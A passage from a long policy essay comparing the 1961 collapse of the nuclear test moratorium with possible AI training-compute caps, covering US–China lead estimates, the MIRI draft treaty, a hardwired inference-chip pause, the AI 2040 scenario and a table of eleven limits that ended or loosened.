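The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961, Washington time, that it would resume testing. American intelligence knew about the announcement beforehand, and the White House replied about two hours after the broadcast, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Moscow blamed Western threats over Berlin, where East Germany had begun building the Wall earlier that month. The first explosion followed on 1 September.

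President John F. Kennedy later said in his address *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962) that the Soviet Union had carried out more than 40 tests in two months, the largest at 58 megatons, after many months of secret preparation. As soon as the first bomb went off, the British Foreign Office said that such tests took a considerable time to arrange, so the Russians must have been preparing while they negotiated in Geneva, according to a report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. Nikita Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists in July that tests would resume in the autumn. When the physicist Andrei Sakharov objected that this would mostly help the United States, Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues.

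Preparation was possible because the halt covered only explosions. Weapons laboratories in both countries kept working, so after three years they had many untested designs. The Soviet Union had also readied its test sites and instruments, so it could carry out dozens of tests quickly. Over half of these tests concerned new weapons, according to Kennedy, and 14 had yields of one megaton or more.

On 5 September 1961, Kennedy ordered underground nuclear tests to resume (Kennedy 1961, *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*), and the first American test took place ten days later. But the United States was not ready to test in the atmosphere, where it could try larger weapons and study their effects on radar and missiles. In November, Kennedy ordered preparations for atmospheric tests, which began in late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet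 series started.

The yearly counts from the Arms Control Association, an American nonprofit, show the rush before the halt and the burst after it:

| Country | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 96 | 47 |
| Soviet Union | 16 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 79 | 0 |
| Britain | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
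| Total | 55 | 116 | 0 | 3 | 71 | 178 | 50 |

If the three countries that stopped testing had continued at their 1957 rate, they would have carried out 220 tests from 1959 to 1962. They carried out 246, all in the last 16 months of that period. By this measure they made up for all the testing they had missed, which is the full catch-up case in the earlier formula for a jump in training compute. The comparison overstates the catch-up, because testing was growing before the halt and would probably have stayed above the 1957 rate. The number of explosions is also a poor measure of how much each side learned from them.

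### From a broken halt to a treaty

Kennedy told Americans in March 1962 that the Soviet tests had not produced nuclear superiority, but he was worried about the next series. If the United States stood still while Soviet scientists built on what they had learned, he said, it might lose its ability to deter an attack. He therefore authorised the atmospheric tests, but offered to cancel them if the Soviet Union signed a test ban with inspections before they began.

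Kennedy also ruled out another halt without inspections. Some people had suggested that the United States could stop testing but stay ready to resume. Kennedy replied that his administration had studied the idea and found it unworkable, because the best scientists would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never happen, and large laboratories could not stay alert while they waited for another country to break an agreement. In January 1963 he postponed underground tests in Nevada to help the negotiations, but repeated that he would not accept another indefinite moratorium (Kennedy, 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*).

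The three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and it took effect in October. It bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground because the parties could not agree on how to detect violations there. A party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

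None of the three has tested in the banned places since. The treaty restricted them much less than the moratorium had because it allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out 45 of these in 1964 alone. American military leaders also supported the treaty only on condition that a programme keep the country ready to resume atmospheric testing. Kennedy had called permanent readiness impossible a year earlier, but it became possible once the government funded it and the laboratories had underground tests to work on. This readiness reduced what the Soviet Union could gain from a violation, so the United States had less reason to leave the treaty for fear of one.

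### Why each side wants to leave first

A government may abandon a limit that it would prefer to keep, even if it thinks its rival will probably keep it too. Suppose that it values a continued mutual halt at 1 and a simultaneous return to testing at 0, but would lose 4 if the rival resumed first and caught it unprepared. Let p be the probability that the rival leaves first. Keeping to the halt is then worth

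(1 − p) × 1 − p × 4 = 1 − 5p.

This is positive only while p is below 20%. Above that, the government does better by leaving now, even if it thinks there is a 75% chance that the rival would have stayed.

Preparation changes this calculation for both sides. If the government gets its test sites ready and so cuts its possible loss from 4 to 2, the highest p at which it will stay rises from 20% to about 33%. But a rival with the original losses may notice these preparations and raise its estimate of the chance of a sudden exit from 15% to 25%. That is above its limit of 20%, so it leaves, even if the first government was only being careful.

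The American evidence on 1961 only partly fits this account. According to the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), Soviet leaders probably believed in the spring of 1961 that the United States would soon resume testing and take the blame for ending the moratorium. But by July or August, it appeared that Washington had made no such decision. The Soviet Union seems to have resumed testing after its fear of being second had eased.

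The analysts gave more weight to other motives. They thought the Soviet military increasingly wanted new data, and the State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) lists missile defence as probably the most urgent need. They also thought the dispute over Berlin almost certainly played a major part in the timing, according to the text released by the CIA (1961). These are informed guesses, written a week after the first explosion without access to Soviet deliberations. Plausibly, fear that the United States would leave the moratorium encouraged the Soviet Union to prepare, and it could then resume testing whenever that suited it.

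Preparations to exceed an AI training cap would be harder to recognize than preparations for a nuclear test. A test site has few other uses, but a company under a cap on single training runs would still have commercial reasons to build data centers. Its foreign rivals could not tell whether it was preparing to exceed the cap or just serving more customers. Kennedy's objection to staying ready to test would not apply to AI, because the same engineers and chips would be busy with legal work. A developer could begin a very large run within days of a decision to leave the agreement. The other side might not find out until the run was over, because a training run produces no blast or fallout.

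### How far ahead the United States is

The leading companies are American, so a unilateral American cap would be under pressure from the start if people thought China was close behind. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei argued that American companies' lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. If they slow down by more than that lead, he wrote, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead.

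A December 2026 essay in ChinaTalk estimates the American lead by adjusting a figure from Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models trail the best American ones by about seven months on average. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for a while, and Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The essay therefore adds about two months.

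The essay then uses figures from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, to estimate how far behind China would be without American progress to follow. The institute estimates that leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the leading Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, it thinks this should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 months of that lead through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The essay argues that Chinese companies save further time by buying training data once it is cheaper, reading about techniques that have already worked and, in some cases, stealing secrets.

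The 13-month figure is consistent with the growth rates given earlier. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms multiply its effect by three, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A 16-fold advantage then equals a lead of a little over 12 months. By the same arithmetic, American companies that gave up half their compute would fall back about three months. This supports the essay's conclusion that restrictions on compute would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

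The essay also considers a rule requiring companies to hold back finished models for safety testing. If American companies held their models for six more months, Chinese developers would have to wait six more months to copy them, so the gap in capability might stay the same or widen. The essay concludes that the United States could probably regulate AI without first reaching an agreement with China.

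That conclusion is stronger for a moderate or short restriction than for a fixed cap lasting several years. If the 16-fold ratio also holds for the largest training runs, and American runs use 10^27 FLOP, Chinese ones use about 6 × 10^25. Under a cap of 10^27, Chinese developers would catch up in FLOP in about 21 months at the recent growth rate, or later if they remained short of chips. Under the 10^25 limit in the Sanders–Casar bill, they would be ahead in FLOP from the first day. American companies would probably still have better algorithms, but the cap's opponents could quote the simple FLOP comparison.

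The estimate also depends heavily on how well distillation works, and the evidence on that is thin. Anthropic says that hiding its models' full reasoning and detecting extraction attempts may have cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around these measures. Hiding reasoning protects coding ability less well, because customers can see a coding model's edits and commands, and a Chinese developer can check copied solutions by running tests. The essay reports that China has relied on American models most in coding, and is closest to them there. Coding is important for cyberattacks and for automating AI research, so the average lead may overstate the American advantage in the abilities that worry governments most.

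### A lead that never feels large enough

A precise estimate may not settle the argument. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, says that on a trip to Washington several people told her the United States should get further ahead of China before slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Amodei's essay doesn't give one either, and recommends keeping the lead "as large as possible".

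Qian argues that fear of losing to China, more than any measurement, determines how large a lead people want. When benchmarks show that Chinese models are behind, people point to some other Chinese advantage. She examines six of these claimed advantages and finds that most are resources or ambitions rather than abilities. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

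On this view, the demand to "get ahead first" can postpone any limit forever. It would also threaten a limit already in force, because each Chinese success would become a reason to lift it. DeepSeek's cheap and capable model prompted this kind of reaction in early 2025, and Qian thinks many people in Washington have not recovered from the shock. She is less persuasive if she means that the remaining worry is irrational. Benchmarks cover only models that outsiders can test, so a government might reasonably want a margin for projects it cannot see. That is a reason to choose a margin, but few of the people demanding a larger lead have chosen one.

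A mutual limit would reduce the need for a lead, but China would have to agree to it. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development, presumably by cutting off chips and other inputs, to obtain a deal that binds both countries. The Washington Naval Treaty gives their premise some support. It held Japan's battleship tonnage to three fifths of the American or British total, and Japanese resentment of that ratio was one reason Japan left the treaty.

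The threat would work best while China depends on American technology, and that dependence is already limited. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy under licence, while China tries to build its own. He also thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. If he is right, American pressure could remain useful for some time, but China would have a growing incentive to leave the deal as its own chips improved. The deal would need to offer China other benefits to outlast the threat.

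### What Washington and Beijing have said

Both governments reacted coldly to Amodei's call to slow down, published on 12 September. On 14 September, President Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that the warnings about AI were a "hoax" and that the United States had to beat China, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. Asked the same day about the American companies' calls for a slowdown, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised fear-mongering and "vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-backed Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI.

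Guo was more conciliatory a day later. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from getting out of control and mentioned a new version of China's safety framework. He said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that no country or company could find a solution alone, but China did not offer to slow its own developers.

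Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the White House to hold regular talks and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American statement called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese statement called it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

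Bessent said on 10 November that the talks would also cover ways to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met in Shenzhen nine days later and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the meeting included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's official account was more general, saying Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

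On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" because AI might be "too super". He had been reluctant to add guardrails in September, and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a new position for him. It also reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. The two presidents are expected to meet again in Miami in December.

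Neither government has promised to limit training. War on the Rocks (2026), a national security publication, wrote before the Shenzhen meeting that the talks and incident channel would not restrain AI development in either country and could not be enforced. It compared them to Cold War measures that reduced the risk of misunderstanding, such as the 1963 telegraph hotline between Washington and Moscow. It also wrote that the great powers had little interest in new arms control after New START expired.

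Such measures could still help a later cap survive. In the example above, a government leaves when it puts the chance of a sudden exit above 20%. A credible answer to its questions about a suspicious data center might keep that estimate lower. But an answer helps only to the extent that the government can check it, and a rival may refuse to answer, as Japan did when asked about its battleships in 1938.

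### Promises that depend on competitors

AI companies have the same problem with one another. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models. The company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei later took a similar position towards China, in that how much slowing is acceptable again depends on the size of the lead.

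OpenAI adopted a different condition in 2025. Its safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Luisa Rodriguez (2026) of 80,000 Hours describes. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the change to its requirements publicly, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. This works much like the naval escalator clause, except that OpenAI makes all these judgements itself and does not have to consult anyone.

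Neither clause has prevented short pauses, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026. A company can probably recover from a delay of a few weeks. Rodriguez argues that this will change if AI takes over AI research. A company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind, but a competitor with thousands of automated researchers might do several months' work in that time. Each company would then have a stronger reason to use its exception and to expect competitors to use theirs.

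A legal cap would remove much of this pressure within one country because it would bind every developer. American companies could no longer cite one another to justify a large training run, but they could still cite China. A company that wanted the cap lifted would have good reason to present the American lead as small.

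## Proposals designed to be hard to reverse

Most of the limits described so far ended soon after someone decided to end them. A president signed an order, or a government announced new bomb tests and carried out the first within two days. Three recent proposals are meant to make it slower and harder to get from that decision to the first large training run. Under an agreement proposed by the research institute MIRI, a state that withdrew would have to give up its AI chips. A group of academics proposes stopping factories from making chips that can train frontier models. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, has written a scenario in which the United States and China plan the end of a pause as carefully as its beginning.

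### The MIRI agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty for the United States and China to lead. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse. Developers could add at most 10^23 FLOP of training to a model that existed before the agreement.

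The draft relies on inspectors knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, each state would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so one small undeclared cluster poses little threat. The draft also bans research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues expect that, without this ban, the compute needed for a given capability would keep falling by a factor of about three each year, until inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers.

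The agreement has no expiry date. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, could amend it only by consensus, so neither government could raise the ceiling alone. A review conference would meet every three years, but the limits would stay in force if it agreed on nothing. The accompanying paper suggests some conditions for lifting the limits, including a years-long record of success in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The treaty text does not include these conditions, so the two governments would still have to agree on when the danger had passed.

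The consensus rule that stops either government from repealing the cap alone also makes the cap hard to lower. Suppose researchers secretly kept improving their methods until 10^24 FLOP was enough to train a dangerous model. The director of the treaty's technical body could lower the cap immediately, but only for 30 days. After that, either government could veto the change, leaving in place a cap too high to prevent dangerous training.

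### What a departing state would owe

A party may withdraw under an "extraordinary events" clause of the kind used in several nuclear treaties, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must place its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under control approved by the Executive Council, or permanently disable them. It must also help the other parties certify that it can no longer train or run dangerous systems. Scher and colleagues say they could not readily find duties this extensive in earlier treaties.

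A draft from two years earlier has much lighter terms. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, chose the same ceiling but let a state leave with its chips:

| Provision | MIRI draft, 2025 | Miotti's draft, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Oversight begins above | 10^22 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP |
| Review | Every three years | At least once a year |
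| Who can lift the ban | The United States and China together | A future international agency, on "compelling evidence" of safety |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 6 months |
| Duties on leaving | Surrender or disable large clusters and chip-making equipment | Explain the reasons |

Under Miotti's terms, a state could prepare during its six months' notice and start a training run the day after it left. The million-chip cluster described earlier would reach 10^27 FLOP about a month later. The agency that could lift the ban would also do research on controlling very powerful AI, so it would judge the success of its own work. Critics of the recombinant DNA rules objected to a similar arrangement at NIH.

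### Whether anyone would hand over the chips

A state that leaves a treaty because it feels threatened has little reason to disarm. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece in the Free Beacon, notes that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since that treaty began, and it mostly credits American military protection with stopping others. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea is the only one of its roughly 190 members to have announced its withdrawal.

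Exit duties could still be useful if the departing state ignored them. Inspectors would already know where its clusters were, and a refusal to give up those clusters would be a clear warning. But the warning might come late, because a state that still has a million working chips can finish a very large training run within weeks. The time other parties gain depends on who physically controls the chips.

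The notes to the MIRI draft mention two ways to make withdrawal harder, which the draft itself leaves out. The United States and China could install killswitches in each other's large clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's. They could also require new chips to have locks that stop them working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. Chips with a killswitch run until somebody acts, whereas licensed chips stop if officials do nothing or can't agree. This makes a licence the stronger safeguard, but also the more dangerous one in an unrelated dispute. The same chips would run AI services that businesses and hospitals use every day, and a government could threaten to cut off those services over trade or Taiwan.

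States could also keep key clusters in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner left the agreement. Iran did something similar under the 2015 nuclear deal when it shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia. It also took roughly two thirds of its centrifuges out of service. Together these steps lengthened its breakout time, the time it needed to produce enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. *AI breakout time* proposes using breakout time as a design aim for an AI pause.

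The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then exceeded them step by step. By 2022, American officials estimated that it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in a few weeks. Sending uranium abroad had gained time, but Iran still had stored centrifuges and the engineers who could run them.

The Iran deal failed because the United States left, and exit duties offer little protection against that kind of withdrawal. If the United States announced that it was leaving an AI agreement, China would probably not wait a year to see whether American chips were really going abroad. The MIRI terms would work best against a middle-sized country facing the United States and China together.

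### Armed enforcement and the power of the council

If a state kept its chips and began a forbidden run, the MIRI draft would let other parties stop it by force, including through cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers. These measures apply to states that have left the agreement or never joined it. The draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as aimed at superintelligence. A country could therefore risk an airstrike over a run of 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

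Scher and colleagues reply that governments already act this way when they feel threatened enough, and that written rules would restrain them. Under these rules, an attacker could use force only as a last resort, and would have to keep it proportionate, publish its reasons and stop once the threat was gone. Their precedents include Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iran nor Iraq, their other example, had nuclear weapons. A strike on an American or Chinese data center could start a nuclear war, so the threat is least believable against the two countries with the most chips.

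Force can also end the inspections that a pause depends on. Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency within weeks of the 2025 strikes. Inspectors left Iraq just before the American and British bombing of 1998 and did not return for almost four years.

The two founding members, the United States and China, would also have a veto that other countries lack. The Executive Council needs consensus to order a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, so either founder could block an inspection of its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement or that one of its attacks was unjustified. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run independent intelligence efforts, and blocking an inspection would at least raise suspicion.

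Scher and colleagues respond to the broader worry about authoritarian control by comparing their agreement with the outcome they expect without it, in which a private company builds superintelligence and leaves perhaps one to ten people in charge of it. The comparison strongly favours the agreement if that outcome is only a few years away, but if it is decades away, the chip register and the monitoring of researchers' employment would start immediately to prevent a distant danger. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They want to avoid any new regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

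### A pause built into the chips

The hardwired pause would limit what a government could do after deciding to leave. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed it in a working paper in early October 2026. Factories would stop making chips capable of training frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models, for example to answer a question.

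*Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, by three members of the group, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, mentions chips with the weights of one approved model fixed in their circuits. Training works by changing the weights, so such a chip can't train a new model. Companies already make some chips of this kind, but buyers have little reason to choose them while better models keep coming out. A pause would remove that drawback. As these inference-only chips became plentiful, governments would retire the older chips that can train models. The English version of the article, in Mint, adds that scientists could keep some training-capable chips in "preserves" under international control, for declared research.

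Eichengreen and colleagues say the pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, gave Nautilus an estimate of "maybe 10 years" and said the plan assumes that both the United States and China take part.

The condition about efficiency matters because better methods could greatly reduce the number of chips needed to train a model. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, said in the same interview that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips and probably four to six months to train. If the compute needed for such a model fell threefold every year, about 400 chips could train it in the same time after five years, and two chips after ten. Progress would probably be much slower once researchers had few chips for testing new methods. But Barnett's study, described earlier, found that about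 half of recent innovations needed no more computing speed than eight H100s provide. A ten-year pause may therefore also need the research ban in MIRI's proposal, or something close to it.

Governments have a good chance of noticing if someone makes forbidden chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Secret factories for frontier chips are not feasible today. *The Closing Window* (2026) says new production is much easier to track than chips already sold, but warns that a manufacturing method without huge factories would change this, a possibility it calls speculative.

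### How long rebuilding would take

In its first years, a hardwired pause would be as easy to reverse as an ordinary ban, because the old chips would still exist. Fithian told Nautilus that governments would have to find and register nearly all of them and verify that nobody was using them for training. A government that left the pause during this period could begin a large training run almost immediately.

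Once governments had retired the old chips, a government that wanted to train again would need new ones. Eichengreen and colleagues do not estimate how long that would take, but production figures allow a rough guess. Epoch AI estimates that the world added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, or a million every four weeks. A chip takes several months to manufacture, and engineers would first have to revive an old design or finish a new one. The data centers would already exist, since inference-only chips need buildings and power too. One or two years seems plausible for a government with access to the factories, though it might need less if it had secretly kept a design up to date.

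Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments had decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might take "a decade or more" to build the infrastructure. They chose a milder plan so that people could keep using today's AI. A hardwired pause is a similar compromise. It costs the economy much less because the factories keep running, but a factory that makes inference chips one year can make training chips the next.

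Access to the factories would be very unequal. Most of them are in Taiwan and South Korea, and their most important suppliers are in countries allied with the United States, so the United States could probably resume production long before China could. China therefore has a reason to use the pause to build its own supply chain, which would let it end the pause on its own and weaken everyone's control over production. Fithian says China has come closest to a complete national supply chain but is still far from having one, though that may not hold for a decade.

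The pause would have some wealthy defenders. Eichengreen and colleagues warn that the developers of the approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stop them. These companies would want the pause to continue because it would keep better models off the market, whereas the usual lobbying problem is that the richest companies have the most to gain from ending a cap. Strict price regulation would reduce the unfairness, but it would also give the companies less reason to defend the pause.

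### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026, AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Gan, the two countries reach a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Semafor describes a shorter pause of "a couple of years". During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count the chips, and developers train only in audited clusters.

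Unlike the other two proposals, Plan A pauses development after AI has become extremely useful. Large numbers of expert-level AI systems would spend the pause working on alignment, and development would resume with the methods they found. If they found none that worked, the pause could go on indefinitely. In Plan A's scenario, the research succeeds and development restarts in 2040. A real agreement would have to specify who decides whether the research has succeeded.

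The restart would also need its own rules, because installed compute would increase about 1,000-fold over a five-year pause at the growth rate in Gan's model. According to Gan's companion paper, the AI Futures Project has warned that compute left unused under an agreement could cause a very fast takeoff when the agreement ends.

A bigger problem is that the pause may not survive until 2040. Gan models two countries that have paused, with one six months behind the other. Each could secretly resume, so each pays for monitoring to discourage the other. A violation is tempting if it could succeed before the other country reacts. At the start of the pause, the country behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. As compute grows, the same work takes less time, and 24 months into the pause it would take only 5.7 months. The less time there is to react, the more monitoring each country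 needs. Once the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement, cooperation is no longer worth it to both.

In Gan's example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months. Verified safety research by both countries would extend the agreement to 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring instead would extend it to 31.8 months. Both are short of the 60 months Plan A needs.

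These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. Gan chose how much each country values winning, and the pause in the model starts at a lower level of AI ability than the one in Plan A. The mechanism is still convincing, and it suggests that the AI Futures Project should borrow from the hardwired pause. The time to react shrinks because the stock of chips that a cheater could use keeps growing. If governments retired training-capable chips, that stock would shrink, and a secret advance would take longer each year.

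Plan A's remedy for concentrated power may make this problem worse. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would make AI laboratories more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. That would reduce the danger of one government or company controlling superintelligence, but it would also make the two sides more equal. In Gan's model, a country with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Pausing at a high level, as Plan A does, has a similar effect. *AI breakout time* argues that a higher threshold gives a violator a shorter route to dangerous capabilities, because stronger models speed up work on their successors.

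Semafor thought the plan read like a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, replied that the aim was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped more politically skilled people would build on it. His reply is a fair defence of publishing the plan, but it doesn't make the deal more likely. Some of the cooperation in the plan is more realistic than it was in July, because the US and China have begun talks about AI incidents and testing, though they have not publicly discussed a pause.

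### The price of waiting

A pause that is hard to reverse will be harmful if it turns out to have been unnecessary. Plan A's supporters say the harm would be small because existing AI would keep spreading through the economy. Rodriguez and Cox report that the scenario still has "economic growth roughly doubling every year". That figure is an assumption about AI nobody has built yet, and a pause at today's level would come without that growth to offset the harm. Still, companies have barely begun to use the models they already have, which supports the weaker claim that wider use would offset some of the harm.

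Economic growth is also a poor measure of what people might lose. About 60 million people die each year, so roughly 600 million would die during a ten-year delay, or about 7% of the people now alive. Even if we generously assume that superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, the delay would save lives on balance if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 7 percentage points. In an AI Futures Project example that Gan uses, strict safety rules cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, five times the reduction needed. By the same arithmetic, someone who puts the original risk at 5% would reject a ten-year delay. The calculation leaves out future generations, who would strengthen the case for waiting, and the possibility that a pause collapses halfway and leaves the danger as large as before.

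The harm from a pause also depends on whether anyone can end it once it has served its purpose. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that an indefinite pause would be substantially worse than a brief one. The paper divides earlier moratoriums into those that people soon lifted, such as the pauses on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research, and those that legislators later turned into indefinite bans. A treaty written to keep impatient governments from ending a pause early would be more likely to become an indefinite ban.

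Scher and colleagues accept this risk because nobody knows how long alignment research will take, and they want an agreement that could last for decades if necessary. They expect that leaders could later choose a shorter halt, but their consensus rule would require both founding members to agree. Either might refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as keeping a richer rival from pulling ahead. A government convinced that the danger had passed could then either stay under the ban or leave and give up its chips.

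## What the cases share and which safeguards fit which route

The table lists eleven limits that ended or loosened, each by a route that could also end a compute cap. The first six ended all at once, and the other five loosened in steps.

| Limit | Legal form | Who could end it | Notice | What ended it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting duty above 10^26 operations, 2025 | Executive order | The president | None | A new president's signature | A voluntary scheme 17 months later |
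| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Agency rule | The Commerce Department, or Congress and the president | None | An order not to enforce it | Narrower guidance, with the rule still on the books |
| New START, 2026 | Treaty with an end date | Either country | Five years | No new agreement | No limits, but no visible build-up after ten months |
| Assault weapons ban, 2004 | Statute with a sunset clause | Either chamber or the president | Ten years | No vote in the House | State bans, and little early change in output |
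| Eviction moratorium, 2021 | Agency order | The CDC, Congress or a court | Eight weeks' warning from one justice | A Supreme Court ruling | A gradual rise in evictions |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1961 | Parallel promises | Any of three governments | Under two days | A Soviet decision | 246 tests by the end of 1962, then a treaty |
| Restriction on two Anthropic models, 2026 | Letter to one company | The Commerce Secretary | Four days between partial and full release | A negotiated settlement | Security commitments from the company |
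| Gain-of-function pause, 2017 | Funding pause with an end condition | Health officials | Condition public for 11 months | A published review framework | Project-by-project review, and a new pause in 2025 |
| Battleship size limit, 1938 | Treaty with an escalator clause | Any party | Three months | Japan's refusal to answer a question | A limit 29% higher, until the war |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest run, 2026 | Company policy | OpenAI | None | OpenAI's own judgement | Another pause about three weeks later |
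| Recombinant DNA guidelines, 1979–1982 | Funding conditions | NIH | Months of public debate | New evidence and pressure from researchers | Looser rules, some of them still mandatory |

No legislature voted to repeal the limit in any of these cases. The eleven are not a random sample, so they don't show that repeal votes are rare, but they do show that a limit can end in many ways without one. Supporters of a cap who prepare only for a repeal vote could lose the cap to a deadline, a judge or a single official.

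Long notice did not make the endings more gradual. The expiry dates of New START and the assault weapons ban were known years ahead, yet each ended on a single day with nothing to replace it. NIH had no end date for its DNA rules and took more than three years to loosen them. The difference was that NIH stayed in charge throughout and had to decide at each step which rules would apply next, whereas nobody had that role after New START expired.

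The motives of the people who loosen a limit probably matter as much as the limit's design. Most of those who loosened limits in steps still believed the danger was real, or were at least accountable for it, while President Trump revoked the reporting duty because he disliked the policy behind it. A careful schedule for loosening a cap will not stop a hostile president from ignoring it.

Only the nuclear moratorium led to a clear surge, and it ended with less warning than almost any other limit. AI developers would probably have a lot of unused capacity when the limit ended, as the weapons laboratories did but the gun makers did not.

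### How often treaties and programmes end

Countries seldom leave treaties. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 (3.5%) had lost at least one member. The share was higher for older treaties, at 14% for those concluded in the first five years after the war.

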